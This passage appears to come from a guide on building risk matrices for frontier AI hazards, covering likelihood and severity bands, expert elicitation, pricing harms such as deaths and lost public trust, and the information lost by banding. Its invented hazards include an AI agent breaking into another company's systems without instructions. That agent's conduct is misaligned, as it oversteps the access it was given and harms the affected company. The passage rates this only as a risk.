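Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, repeated the comparison with 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers who saw the numerical range beside the phrase again came closer to the IPCC's meaning than readers who had to look it up, and they distinguished better between phrases. So printing numbers helps if they are right next to the phrase. Even then, many readers gave answers outside the printed range.

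The participants in these experiments were members of the public reading sentences about the climate, and directors may well interpret the terms more accurately. But the experiments mostly concerned larger probabilities than those of the worst AI hazards. A director who took "very unlikely" to mean 20% would overstate the 0.3% likelihood of hazard C by a factor of more than sixty.

Official scales also use different words for the same probability. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the UK register draws on a standard vocabulary from British intelligence, in which 5–25% is "highly unlikely". In the 2026 guide, the government describes a pandemic with an unknown pathogen as having a "High" likelihood, which also means 5–25%. Both descriptions are defensible, because a one-in-ten chance is low compared with a coin toss but high compared with the chance of most national disasters.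 But a minister who heard only the words would think they referred to different probabilities.

Definitions that look precise can also be ambiguous. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics. One exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times per year" and the next covers those that an average driver meets "once a month or more often". A situation that arises six times a year could arguably go in either. The choice can change a component's safety class, and Krisper estimates that dropping from the strictest class to the next can halve the development effort. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to choose a lower likelihood band if that allowed it to release a model without further safeguards.

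### Bands that grow by a constant factor

Designers usually make each likelihood band's limits a fixed multiple of those of the band below, because bands of equal width work badly for rare events. If a scale from 0% to 100% were divided into five bands of 20 percentage points each, hazards B and C, at 4% and 0.3%, would both go in the bottom band, although B is about thirteen times as likely.

In the UK register the multiple is five. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and has the same five ranges as the 2023 one. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, also expressed the ranges as frequencies out of 500, which makes the multiplication easier to see. With the three invented hazards added, each rated over twelve months and with safeguards in place, the scale looks like this:

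| Band | Likelihood | Out of 500 | Illustrative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 125 | A: AI agent breaks into another company's systems (30%) |
| 4 | 5–25% | 25–125 | |
| 3 | 1–5% | 5–25 | B: AI-assisted cyberattack disables critical infrastructure (4%) |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1–5 | C: AI-assisted biological attack (0.3%) |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Fewer than 1 | |

Local bodies use the same ranges. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers emergencies in one English county, shows a percentage range and a label, from "Very low" to "Very High", under each column. This is close to the format that worked best in the climate experiments.

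A company that copies these bands should choose the period carefully. The UK government rates accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster. At a constant rate, hazard B would have a likelihood of 7.8% over two years and move up to band 4, while hazard C would reach 0.6% and stay in band 2. Hazard A, in which an AI agent breaks into a company without instructions from anyone, is neither clearly an accident nor clearly a malicious act. Using a single period for every hazard avoids having to classify it, and twelve months is easier to defend than five years when the technology is changing quickly.

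Both ends of the scale also need adjusting for AI. According to the Cabinet Office, the top band starts as low as 25% because everything in the register is relatively unlikely. That isn't true of every AI hazard. After the break-ins of summer 2026, an assessor might put the real-world counterpart of hazard A well above 90%, yet it would get the same rating as the invented 30%. An extra boundary at, say, 75% would separate the two. For more common hazards, probability stops being informative because the register measures the chance that an event happens at least once, which is over 99% whether agents break out five times a year on average or fifty. For those hazards, the matrix should give the expected number of events a year instead.

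The lowest UK band, "under 0.2%", covers both one in a thousand and one in a billion. This may not matter much for a national register, since officials leave out the most far-fetched scenarios. But for an AI hazard that could kill millions, the difference could decide whether the company releases the model. Wisakanto and colleagues use nine likelihood levels for this reason, from between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 down to less than one in a trillion. A simpler fix is to extend the UK scale downwards with bands of 0.04–0.2% and 0.008–0.04%.

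Krisper notes that a scale with few levels is easier to use but coarser, and that people tend to avoid the extremes. He suggests sometimes adding a level beyond the most extreme one the designer expects to need, so that assessors will be willing to use the one before it. The width of the bands should reflect how well anyone can estimate the hazards. If competent experts differ by a factor of ten, bands that grow by a factor of two will mostly record noise. Banding discards some of the detail in a forecast, so the team should also write down the percentage.

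### Finding a probability without a record of past events

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of past cases. For hazard C there is nothing comparable, so the team has to build an estimate from its parts. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend dividing a scenario into steps and estimating the probability of each one, given that the earlier steps have happened. For hazard B, an illustrative calculation might be:

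| Step | Probability, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| A sufficiently capable model is available to attackers during the year | 80% |
| A serious group uses it to attack an essential service | 25% |
| The attack cuts off the service to 100,000 people for a day | 20% |
| All three | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 4% |

The 20% applies only "given the steps before". It is the success rate of a serious group, rather than an average hacker, that has a capable model and that safeguards have failed to stop from using it. British officials use a similar breakdown for malicious acts. They assess the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine the three into a percentage that they can plot on the same matrix as floods and accidents.

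A breakdown also shows the team which uncertainty matters most. If the 20% could be anything from 5% to 40%, the overall estimate ranges from 1% to 8%, enough to move hazard B from the bottom of band 3 into band 4. The most useful research would then be a better test of how well real infrastructure resists such attacks, and a more exact figure for the first step would hardly help.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can make a hazard look less likely than it is. Ten steps that each look 70% likely have a combined probability below 3%, so a team can make almost any hazard appear improbable by adding steps. Attackers can also skip steps or find another route, and the estimate has to include every route. A useful check is to have a second team estimate the probability of the whole hazard directly and see whether the two results roughly agree.

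The team can start from records of similar events that happened without AI, where these exist. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method in which researchers first estimate how often an attack succeeds without AI, then use test results and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes each step. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cybersecurity risk. The method suits hazard B much better than hazard C, because there have been many cyberattacks and very few serious biological attacks.

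Most of these numbers depend at some point on expert judgement. In the procedure that Wisakanto and colleagues propose, each assessor makes an estimate independently, which stops the most senior person from deciding the estimate for everyone. If the estimates differ a lot, the assessors compare their assumptions and may revise their figures, but they don't have to agree. They record their evidence and reasoning, including how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong.

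There is little reason yet to trust the results for frontier AI in particular. When Wisakanto and colleagues described the proposed tool in 2025, an early version was in its first user tests, and Ziosi and colleagues think the uses and limits of expert elicitation in this field have not been explored enough. The strongest argument for the procedure is that without it, people usually make the same guesses and don't record them.

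### Recording disagreement

Suppose five experts estimate the likelihood of hazard B at 0.5%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 15%. Their answers cover bands 2, 3 and 4. The median, 4%, falls in band 3, but the mean, 5.5%, falls in band 4. To avoid understating the risk, Wisakanto and colleagues would take the highest estimate that survives discussion, which could be 15%.

Taking the median of the experts' estimates keeps one eccentric estimate from deciding the result. The average is the right choice for calculating expected loss if the team considers each expert equally likely to be correct. The highest estimate is the most cautious, but it tends to rise with the number of experts consulted, which gives the company a reason to consult fewer. The team should choose its rule before anyone sees the estimates, so that no one can pick a rule because it gives a convenient band.

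Whichever rule the team adopts, the matrix should show the spread of estimates. In the 2023 UK register, each risk summary has a dot on a small matrix, with lines extending from it to show the uncertainty. Officials also give each score a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. For hazard B, the equivalent would be a mark in band 3, a line from band 2 to band 4 and a note such as "median 4%, range 0.5–15%, low confidence; the experts disagree mainly about how well power companies could contain an attack".

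If the experts fall into two camps, a line isn't enough, and it is better to show two marks and give the reason for each. If half of them think hazard C is close to impossible and the other half put it at 5%, a mark in the middle represents a view nobody holds. Directors can't settle a technical dispute like this, but they can ask whether the company's plans would be adequate if the more worried half were right.

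## Severity bands, and tying them to money

Likelihood is a single quantity, but the harm from one AI hazard can include deaths, stolen data, days without electricity and lost trust in public institutions. To put all of these on one severity axis, the matrix's designer must decide how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. The most explicit method is to convert each harm into money.

### Turning harms into one sum

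An assessor counts each kind of harm in its own unit, such as deaths or days without power, multiplies each count by a price per unit and adds the results. For hazard B, the AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure, the invented $3 billion could consist of $2 billion in lost production, $740 million in repairs and 20 deaths priced at $13 million each.

Stating severity in money lets directors compare a risk with the cost of reducing it, which they can't do with a label such as "major". A safeguard that cut the likelihood of hazard B from 4% to 2% would lower the expected loss by $60 million a year. If the board counts everyone's losses, the safeguard is worth buying for $20 million but not for $100 million.

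Designers who try to avoid putting a price on a death, a practice many people object to, often set one by accident. A band defined as "more than ten deaths or more than $50 million" treats the two outcomes alike, so people who rely on the matrix will give them the same priority. An official price at least has a published source that critics can challenge.

A better objection is that a total doesn't show who was harmed or how. About 230 deaths with no other damage also come to $3 billion, and a regulator could reasonably care more about that attack than about one that mostly stopped factories. The assessor can therefore print the counts beside the total, as in "$3 billion, including 20 deaths".

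### The US military's bands

The current US military standard, 882E, has four severity bands. A hazard goes into a band if it meets any one of the criteria, which also include environmental damage:

| Band | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
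| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

Sums like these go out of date. "Catastrophic" began at $1 million in the 2000 edition of the US Air Force's standard and at $10 million in the 2012 edition, *MIL-STD-882E*, whose foreword lists the higher dollar values among its changes. American consumer prices rose by about a third over those twelve years, so inflation explains little of the increase. A $2 million accident went from "catastrophic" to "critical" only because the threshold moved. A company that revises its bands should therefore rate its old hazards again before it shows directors a trend.

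All three invented hazards fall in the military's top severity band, since even hazard A, the break-in by an AI agent, costs $20 million. The scale suits a programme in which losing one aircraft is a disaster. An AI developer could borrow the layout but would need much higher dollar thresholds to tell its worst hazards apart.

### The UK's bands

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives example limits for deaths, casualties and economic cost, including these:

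| Band | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 edition appears to keep at least the middle band. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the register's "moderate" rating as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Officials gave that rating to a new scenario in which an attacker uses destructive malware to make a water company lose control of its systems. The scenario resembles hazard B, and officials put its likelihood at 5–25%.

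The Cabinet Office assesses more than money and deaths. It scores each risk from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. It then combines the scores into one.

The method of combining the scores can matter more than any of the band limits. Suppose a cyberattack scores 5 for essential services and 1 for everything else. The average is about 1.6, which looks minor, but the highest score is 5, which looks catastrophic. In its 2026 guide, the UK government describes the overall score as driven by the most severe consequences. This is safer for a hazard that does one kind of damage on a huge scale, but it gives the same rating to a hazard that does every kind of damage on that scale.

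Severity ratings can also be badly wrong for familiar hazards. In the 2025 register, a failure of water infrastructure had the lowest severity score, 1. In 2026 it has the highest, four bands up, because UK government analysts concluded that the effects on essential services would be much greater than they had thought. Engineers understand water networks far better than anyone understands AI-assisted attacks, so a severity estimate for an AI hazard needs a range, just as a likelihood does.

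### Switzerland's price list

Swiss officials go further than the British and put a price on every kind of harm they assess. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) sets out twelve indicators of damage, each with eight classes. The lowest class covers damage of up to 50 million Swiss francs (CHF), and the highest covers damage above CHF 50 billion. These are some of the prices:

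| Harm | Price |
|---|---|
| One death | CHF 7.4 million |
| One life-threatening injury or illness | CHF 500,000 |
| One serious injury or illness | CHF 50,000 |
| One person without an essential supply for a day | CHF 500 |
| One square kilometre of damaged ecosystem for a year | CHF 330,000 |

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection puts a price on each type of harm, which it describes as roughly what society would be willing to spend to avoid one more unit of that harm. It then adds up the priced harms for each event. For non-malicious events, its matrix plots this total, in billions of francs, against how often the event is likely to happen.

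The smallest attack that counts as hazard B deprives 100,000 people of a service for a day. The method values that loss at CHF 50 million if the service is drinking water and CHF 5 million if it is electricity, because electricity is "very important" rather than "essential" and has a tenth of the weight. Economic damage comes on top of both figures. The office admits that the weights have no scientific basis and that it developed them while using the method. Critics can at least see the weights and recalculate the total with different ones.

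The office has also updated a price without moving its bands. Between 2016 and 2024, the official Swiss value for a death rose from CHF 6.2 million to CHF 7.4 million. To keep its ratings comparable over time, the office still uses CHF 5 million per death to set the class limits and adds the other CHF 2.4 million directly to the total cost.

The only harm that counts is harm that would not have happened anyway. For a heatwave, that means subtracting the people who would have died of dehydration in a normal summer. An assessor of hazard B would likewise have to subtract the harm that ordinary power cuts cause.

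### Five bands for the example

The three invented hazards range from $20 million to $2 trillion, so the matrix in this example uses bands that grow by a factor of ten:

| Band | Severity | Illustrative hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $10 million | |
| 2 | $10 million to under $100 million | A: AI agent breaks into another company's systems ($20 million) |
| 3 | $100 million to under $1 billion | |
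| 4 | $1 billion to under $10 billion | B: AI-assisted cyberattack disables critical infrastructure ($3 billion) |
| 5 | $10 billion or more | C: AI-assisted biological attack ($2 trillion) |

These are close to the British cost bands, with dollars in place of pounds. At recent exchange rates, A, B and C would fall in the same three bands under the British limits. They would fall in classes 1, 5 and 8 of the eight Swiss classes.

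Hazard B's $3 billion is an average, so a single long outage, at about $21 billion, would be in band 5. Hazard C fits in the top band only because that band has no upper limit.

### Where the $2 trillion comes from

Hazard C's severity figure counts only deaths. Assuming the attack kills about 150,000 people, and valuing each death at $13.2 million, the total is $1.98 trillion. The $13.2 million is the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for 2023, the sum officials use to value a reduction in risk that would prevent one death on average. The department adjusts it for inflation and incomes, so it has risen somewhat since.

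The name misleads many readers, because nobody is valuing a particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $132 to reduce their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. American officials rely mainly on studies of how much more employers pay workers in dangerous jobs. The Swiss figure comes from a study of what people would pay to reduce the risk of accidents and illness.

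A value based on tiny risks can be applied to a disaster like hazard C because, before the attack, the hazard is a tiny risk for each person. With a 0.3% likelihood, the expected number of deaths is 450. If all the victims lived in the United States, each resident's chance of dying in the attack within the year would be a little over one in a million. At $13.2 million per statistical life, removing that risk would be worth about $17 to each resident, or $6 billion for the whole population, the same as the expected loss calculated earlier.

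The $2 trillion is low because it leaves out the cost of treating survivors and the wider effects of so many people dying at once. Hospitals would have to turn patients away, and businesses would close. An assessor can add these losses as separate items. Some people would also pay more to prevent one disaster with 150,000 deaths than to prevent 150,000 accidents that kill one person each. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection keeps this aversion to disasters out of its damage estimates and treats it as something to consider when interpreting the results.

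Hazard C's band hardly depends on the price put on each death. At the Swiss value, 150,000 deaths would cost CHF 1.1 trillion, and they would still reach band 5 at $67,000 each. The price matters much more for smaller disasters. An attack that killed 100 people would be in band 4 at $13 million per death and in band 3 at $7 million. When a hazard is that close to the limit of a band, the assessor should show the band under both prices.

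### Dividing dollars by deaths

Many definitions of serious harm give a number of deaths and a sum of money side by side. Dividing the money by the deaths is a quick way to check whether the two are consistent:

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 882E, "catastrophic" | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million |
| UK register, start of band 1 | 1 death | £1 million | £1 million |
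| UK register, start of band 3 | 41 deaths | £100 million | £2.4 million |
| UK register, start of band 5 | 1,001 deaths | £10 billion | £10 million |
| Swiss analysis, every class limit | 10 to 10,000 deaths | CHF 50 million to 50 billion | CHF 5 million |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
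| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

The two laws use their thresholds to define the harm that developers must guard against. New York amended its Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, so a developer should repeat the calculation with the final wording. OpenAI's framework uses its threshold to define "severe harm". It gives only "thousands" and "hundreds of billions", so the result could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. The $100 million figure uses the low end of both.

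The British scale has a flaw in that its implied price of a death rises with severity. Its limits for deaths grow about fivefold from band to band, while its limits for money grow tenfold. Dividing the money limit by the death limit therefore gives a price that roughly doubles at most steps, from £1 million at the bottom of the scale to £10 million at the top. The Swiss limits grow at the same rate in both columns, so the price stays at CHF 5 million throughout. A corporate matrix copied from the British table would have the same inconsistency.

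The death and dollar thresholds in the table are joined by "or", so either one is enough by itself, and the drafters didn't have to believe that they were equally bad. They may have chosen $1 billion because it is a round number that excludes ordinary accidents. The table therefore doesn't show that California values a life at twice New York's original figure, or that OpenAI values one at $100 million. The laws and OpenAI's framework also count serious injuries together with deaths, whereas a price per death would cover only deaths. In the Swiss method, a life-threatening injury counts for about a tenth as much as a death.

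The division does show which threshold an incident is likely to reach first. At $13 million each, 50 deaths come to $650 million, so California's death threshold is stricter than its $1 billion property threshold. New York's original threshold of 100 deaths came to $1.3 billion, slightly more than its monetary threshold. OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" of deaths comes to between $13 billion and $130 billion, mostly well below its monetary threshold of "hundreds of billions".

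Thresholds joined by "or" can also rank incidents in the wrong order. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property would meet neither of California's thresholds, although the total loss is about $1.4 billion. An attack that kills 51 people and damages no property would meet the first threshold, with a total loss of about $660 million. The law has other conditions, but on severity alone, only the attack with the smaller loss would count.

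This may be acceptable in a law, which needs a threshold that a court can apply without arguing about the price of a death. It causes more trouble in a risk matrix, which is supposed to compare hazards, because readers will treat two outcomes in the same severity band as equally bad. A designer who lists deaths and money side by side should use the same monetary value per death in every band, and add the two kinds of harm together before choosing a band.

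The legal thresholds can still be useful on the matrix. California's $1 billion is the lower limit of band 4 in the example, so a director could see at a glance which hazards are large enough to matter under that part of the law. The match isn't exact, because the law counts property damage, while much of hazard B's $3 billion is lost production.

### Rights and democratic institutions

Some harms have no obvious unit to count. Suppose an AI system helps a government identify and jail its critics, or a flood of convincing fake recordings leads many voters to doubt an election result. Lost wages and the cost of a second vote would be a small part of the harm.

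Swiss officials put a monetary value even on these harms. They match a loss of public confidence in government to one of eight verbal descriptions and use the average cost for that class. A few days of highly critical media coverage is valued at CHF 27 million. Several weeks of damage, with isolated mass demonstrations and perhaps strikes, is valued at CHF 2.7 billion. A lasting loss of confidence, in which local groups organise public life themselves and some turn into vigilantes, is valued at CHF 87 billion. Officials use the same procedure for damage to the country's reputation, cultural heritage and territory.

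The case for putting a price on lost public confidence is that a harm without a price adds nothing to the total. If assessors left it out, an attack on an election would look about as serious as the theft of some office equipment. A rough price at least lets readers weigh the attack against floods and power cuts.

But these prices rest on much less evidence than the price of a death. Officials assign each verbal description to a class, and the class number determines the sum. No separate evidence shows that people would pay CHF 2.7 billion to avoid several weeks of demonstrations. The next class up, with demonstrations throughout the country and prolonged strikes, is priced at CHF 8.7 billion. An assessor's choice between the two classes therefore changes the estimate by CHF 6 billion, the price of about 800 deaths.

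There is a deeper objection to pricing rights, since part of the point of a right is that a government or company may not violate it just because the benefits are larger. If a matrix prices unlawful detention at $1 million per person, people may be tempted to calculate when detention is worthwhile. Prices based on what people would pay could also put a lower value on the rights of poor people, who have less to spend. Defenders of pricing can reply that courts already award money for violations of rights, and that governments with limited budgets make such trade-offs whether or not they write them down. That is a good argument for pricing when a public body has to divide a budget, but a much weaker one when a company is deciding whether to expose people to a risk they never agreed to.

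The safest arrangement for an AI matrix is to rate such harms in words on a separate line, with bands that describe how many people are affected, for how long and whether the damage can be undone. The hazard then takes the higher of its money rating and its verbal rating. This still equates a verbal band with a sum of money, so the designer should ask a few directors or officials whether they consider the two similarly bad.

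Gradual harms may not belong on the matrix. The UK government uses a separate process for "chronic" risks, including slower effects of AI such as a long rise in misinformation, because it finds estimates of probability and severity less useful for them. Its 2026 register has a new entry for interference in democratic processes, which Infosecurity Magazine reports could include attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of voters and leaks of sensitive information. These are sudden events that officials can date. The people responsible for each entry must still explain how chronic risks, including AI, could make the event worse.

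### Extinction

Multiplying the world's 8.2 billion people by $13 million gives about $107 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world economy produces in a year. This treats human extinction as more than 50,000 times as bad as hazard C, in line with the number of deaths. Many people who think about extinction would still consider the figure too low, because it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. The value of a statistical life was also never meant to measure extinction. It depends on people trading small risks against other things they could buy, and after an extinction nobody would be left to benefit from the money.

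The calculation is still defensible as a minimum. If extinction is valued at $107 quadrillion, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of it has an expected loss of about $10.7 trillion, nearly 1,800 times that of hazard C. A board that rejects every estimate as meaningless may spend nothing on the risk, and even a figure that is too low would prevent that.

However, any finite dollar figure for extinction also implies that a large enough profit could compensate for the risk. Some directors would accept that and others would reject the method because of it, a disagreement that money can't settle. It makes more sense to list extinction separately, state its estimated probability and the evidence for that estimate, and set a maximum probability that the company will not exceed whatever the benefits. The board would then have to defend that maximum in public, which is harder than leaving extinction in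 band 5 with everything else above $10 billion.

### The company's loss and society's loss

So far, severity has meant the loss to everyone. A company's own loss can be smaller, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth.

The effect on priorities can be large. The following table takes an invented company worth $30 billion and assumes that it has to pay for all the damage it can afford:

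| Hazard | Society's loss | Society's expected loss | Company's loss | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (30%) | $20 million | $6 million | $20 million | $6 million |
| B (4%) | $3 billion | $120 million | $3 billion | $120 million |
| C (0.3%) | $2 trillion | $6 billion | $30 billion | $90 million |

Hazard C is fifty times as large a risk to society as hazard B, but it is a smaller risk than B to the company's shareholders, who can lose at most $30 billion. Directors who considered only the company's losses would spend their safeguard budget on the cyberattack first, even with correct arithmetic. A larger company would have more reason to worry about C, but even one worth $1 trillion would bear only half of the damage.

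A company can also lose more than society does. If news of hazard A led a customer to move a $200 million contract from the developer to a competitor, the competitor's gain would offset most of the developer's loss for society as a whole. The lost contract would therefore put A in band 3 on the company's scale, while A would stay in band 2 on society's.

Insurance causes a similar difference. A payout reduces the company's loss, but the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection counts insured damage in full because people still pay for it through premiums. It does the same with damage the state compensates, which people pay for through taxes or public debt.

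A board therefore needs two severity ratings for each hazard, one for the company's loss and one for society's. The company's loss matters for insurance, cash reserves and the survival of the business. Its bands should depend on the company's size, since $20 million could ruin a start-up but have little effect on a large firm. Society's loss matters for the decision to release a model. Its bands should be the same for every company, or the same attack could be "catastrophic" in a small developer's filing and "minor" in a large one's.

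A regulator needs the second scale, but has to decide whose losses it covers. The UK government focuses mainly on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. That is natural for a national emergency plan, but it could make a serious hazard look small when an AI model is used worldwide. If 3,000 of hazard C's 150,000 victims lived in the regulator's country, a domestic scale would show about $40 billion of the $2 trillion loss. A filing that several regulators will read should give the worldwide loss and the domestic share separately.

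## How much information the bands discard

A matrix holds less information than the estimates behind it, even if its designer ties every band to a range of money or probability. Whether the lost information matters depends on what the reader has to decide.

A range is better than a bare word. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their report, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favourable odds (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2018). From a band of 25–50%, he would have seen that the odds were no better than even, but not that the estimate was about 30%. That matters if he would have approved the plan at 45% but not at 30%.

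A reader can look up the band for an estimate but can't recover the estimate from the band. *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture from QuantEcon, defines one signal as at least as informative as another if every decision-maker who reasons correctly about probabilities can do at least as well with it. By this definition, an estimate is at least as informative as its band. In practice, the reader also has to know how far to trust the estimate, and a director who treats 4% as exact could do worse with it than with "1–5%".

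Readers can also mistake the range of a band for the uncertainty in the estimate. The designer chose the "1–5%" band before anyone had considered hazard B, the invented AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and the five experts in the earlier example gave estimates from 0.5% to 15%. Krisper points out that banding can make an estimate look more or less certain than it is. A guess that could belong in any of three bands looks more certain, while an estimate accurate to within a fraction of a band looks less certain.

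### Counting the loss in bits

Information theory measures information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and a choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits.

| What the reader receives | Options | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| A colour | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| One likelihood or severity band | 5 | 2.32 bits |
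| A cell | 25 | 4.64 bits |
| A likelihood to the nearest whole percentage | 101 | 6.66 bits |

A director who sees only the colour therefore gets at most about a third of the information in the cell.

Real matrices carry less information than these maximums because assessors don't use all the bands equally. If they put half of all hazards in the middle band, 20% in each band next to it and 5% in each end band, a rating carries 1.86 bits on average.

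The two axes can also give overlapping information. The invented hazards A, B and C are in likelihood bands 5, 3 and 2 and severity bands 2, 4 and 5, so each pair of band numbers adds up to seven. If every hazard followed that pattern, a reader could work out the column from the row, and the second axis would add no information. Three invented examples are weak evidence about real hazards, but where the worst hazards are also the rarest, a cell will carry well under 4.64 bits.

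Measuring information in bits ignores how much each distinction matters. Separating a $20 million loss from a $200 million one counts the same as separating a $20 billion loss from a $200 billion one, though no board would consider the two distinctions equally useful.

### What one cell can contain

Hazard B's cell covers likelihoods of 1–5% and losses of $1–10 billion, so a hazard in that cell could have an expected loss anywhere from $10 million (1% of $1 billion) to $500 million (5% of $10 billion). Expected losses in the cell for hazard C, the AI-assisted biological attack, start at $20 million (0.2% of $10 billion) and have no upper limit.

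According to the original estimates, C's expected loss is $6 billion, fifty times B's $120 million. A reader who had only the two cells couldn't tell which loss was larger, because the cells also allow B's to be almost 25 times C's. Many other pairs of cells have the same problem. Of the other 24 cells in the matrix, twelve overlap with B's cell in expected loss, ten are always lower, and two are always higher.

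Two hazards at opposite corners of B's cell would get the same rating even though one had fifty times the expected loss of the other, an effect Cox calls range compression.

Range compression can also hide the benefit of a safeguard. Halving hazard B's likelihood to 2% would save $60 million a year, as calculated earlier, but leave B in the same cell. For a similar $3 billion hazard, a safeguard that reduced the likelihood from 5.1% to 4.9% would save only $6 million a year but move the hazard down a band. A company that judged its safeguards by movement on the matrix would choose the second, even though the first would save ten times as much.

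### One figure for a whole band

To compare cells or add them up, people often replace each band with a single figure. For the $1–10 billion band there are at least three reasonable choices:

| Method | Severity | Likelihood (1–5% band) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic midpoint | $5.5 billion | 3% | $165 million |
| Geometric midpoint | $3.2 billion | 2.2% | $71 million |
| Average, if values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | $3.9 billion | 2.5% | $97 million |

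The arithmetic midpoint is the right average if losses of $8–9 billion are as common as losses of $1–2 billion. The ratio of the geometric midpoint, √(1 × 10), to the bottom of the band equals the ratio of the top to the midpoint. The last method assumes that losses of $1–2 billion are as common as losses of $4–8 billion, and gives an average of (10 − 1) ÷ ln 10.

Suppose a safeguard would eliminate hazard B for $110 million a year. It is worth buying according to the arithmetic midpoint and the original $120 million estimate, but not according to the other two methods. The logarithmic average is probably the best default for a band this wide, since small losses are usually more common than large ones, but the reader can't check that assumption from the band.

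The assessor faces a similar choice when first picking a severity band. Cox argues that nobody can do this objectively when the consequences are uncertain. For example, an assessor could defend any of three bands for Hazard B. Its average loss is in band 4, but many of the short outages would cost less than $1 billion and belong in band 3, and a long outage belongs in band 5.

### The open top band

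The band for losses of $10 billion or more has no midpoint. To estimate its average, an analyst has to assume how quickly larger losses become rarer. A common choice for extreme losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss in this band exceeds x is ($10 billion ÷ x)^α. Extreme losses become more frequent as the exponent α falls. The average loss is $10 billion × α ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less.

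| Exponent | Median loss | Chance that the loss exceeds $1 trillion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $20 billion |
| 1.1 | $19 billion | About 1 in 160 | $110 billion |
| 1 | $20 billion | 1 in 100 | Infinite |

The median hardly changes between the rows, but the average does, because a few enormous losses account for most of it. An assessor who had seen a dozen losses from one of these distributions would struggle to tell which one they came from.

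The average would equal hazard C's $2 trillion only if the exponent were about 1.005. Nobody could estimate the exponent that precisely from the few serious biological attacks on record.

An infinite average isn't realistic, since the world's possible losses are finite. An analyst can set a ceiling and count every larger loss as equal to it, but the average may then depend on the ceiling. With an exponent of 0.5 and a ceiling of $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, the average is about $2 trillion. With a ceiling of $1 quadrillion, it is about $6.3 trillion. None of these exponents comes from data on AI hazards. They are a reason not to use a default figure for the top band.

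A designer can reduce the problem by adding bands for $10–100 billion, $100 billion to $1 trillion and $1–10 trillion. Hazard C would then fall in the $1–10 trillion band, and the expected loss in its cell would range from $2 billion to $100 billion, entirely above B's range. The highest band would still have no upper limit, but it would start at $10 trillion and contain few hazards.

### What rounding cost real forecasters

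Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when rounded into categories. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave percentage probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

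The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. With three equal bands, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then compared the accuracy of the original and rounded forecasts using the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't.

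They tested two bands, three bands, seven equal bands and the seven unequal bands that the US Director of National Intelligence recommends to analysts. These were the average increases in error:

| Forecasters | Seven official bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
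| Trained teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of participants each year. Their average percentage losses were large partly because their original errors were so small and partly because a few questions raised the averages. Their median losses were 55% with three bands and 142% with two, and the best forecasters still consistently lost the most.

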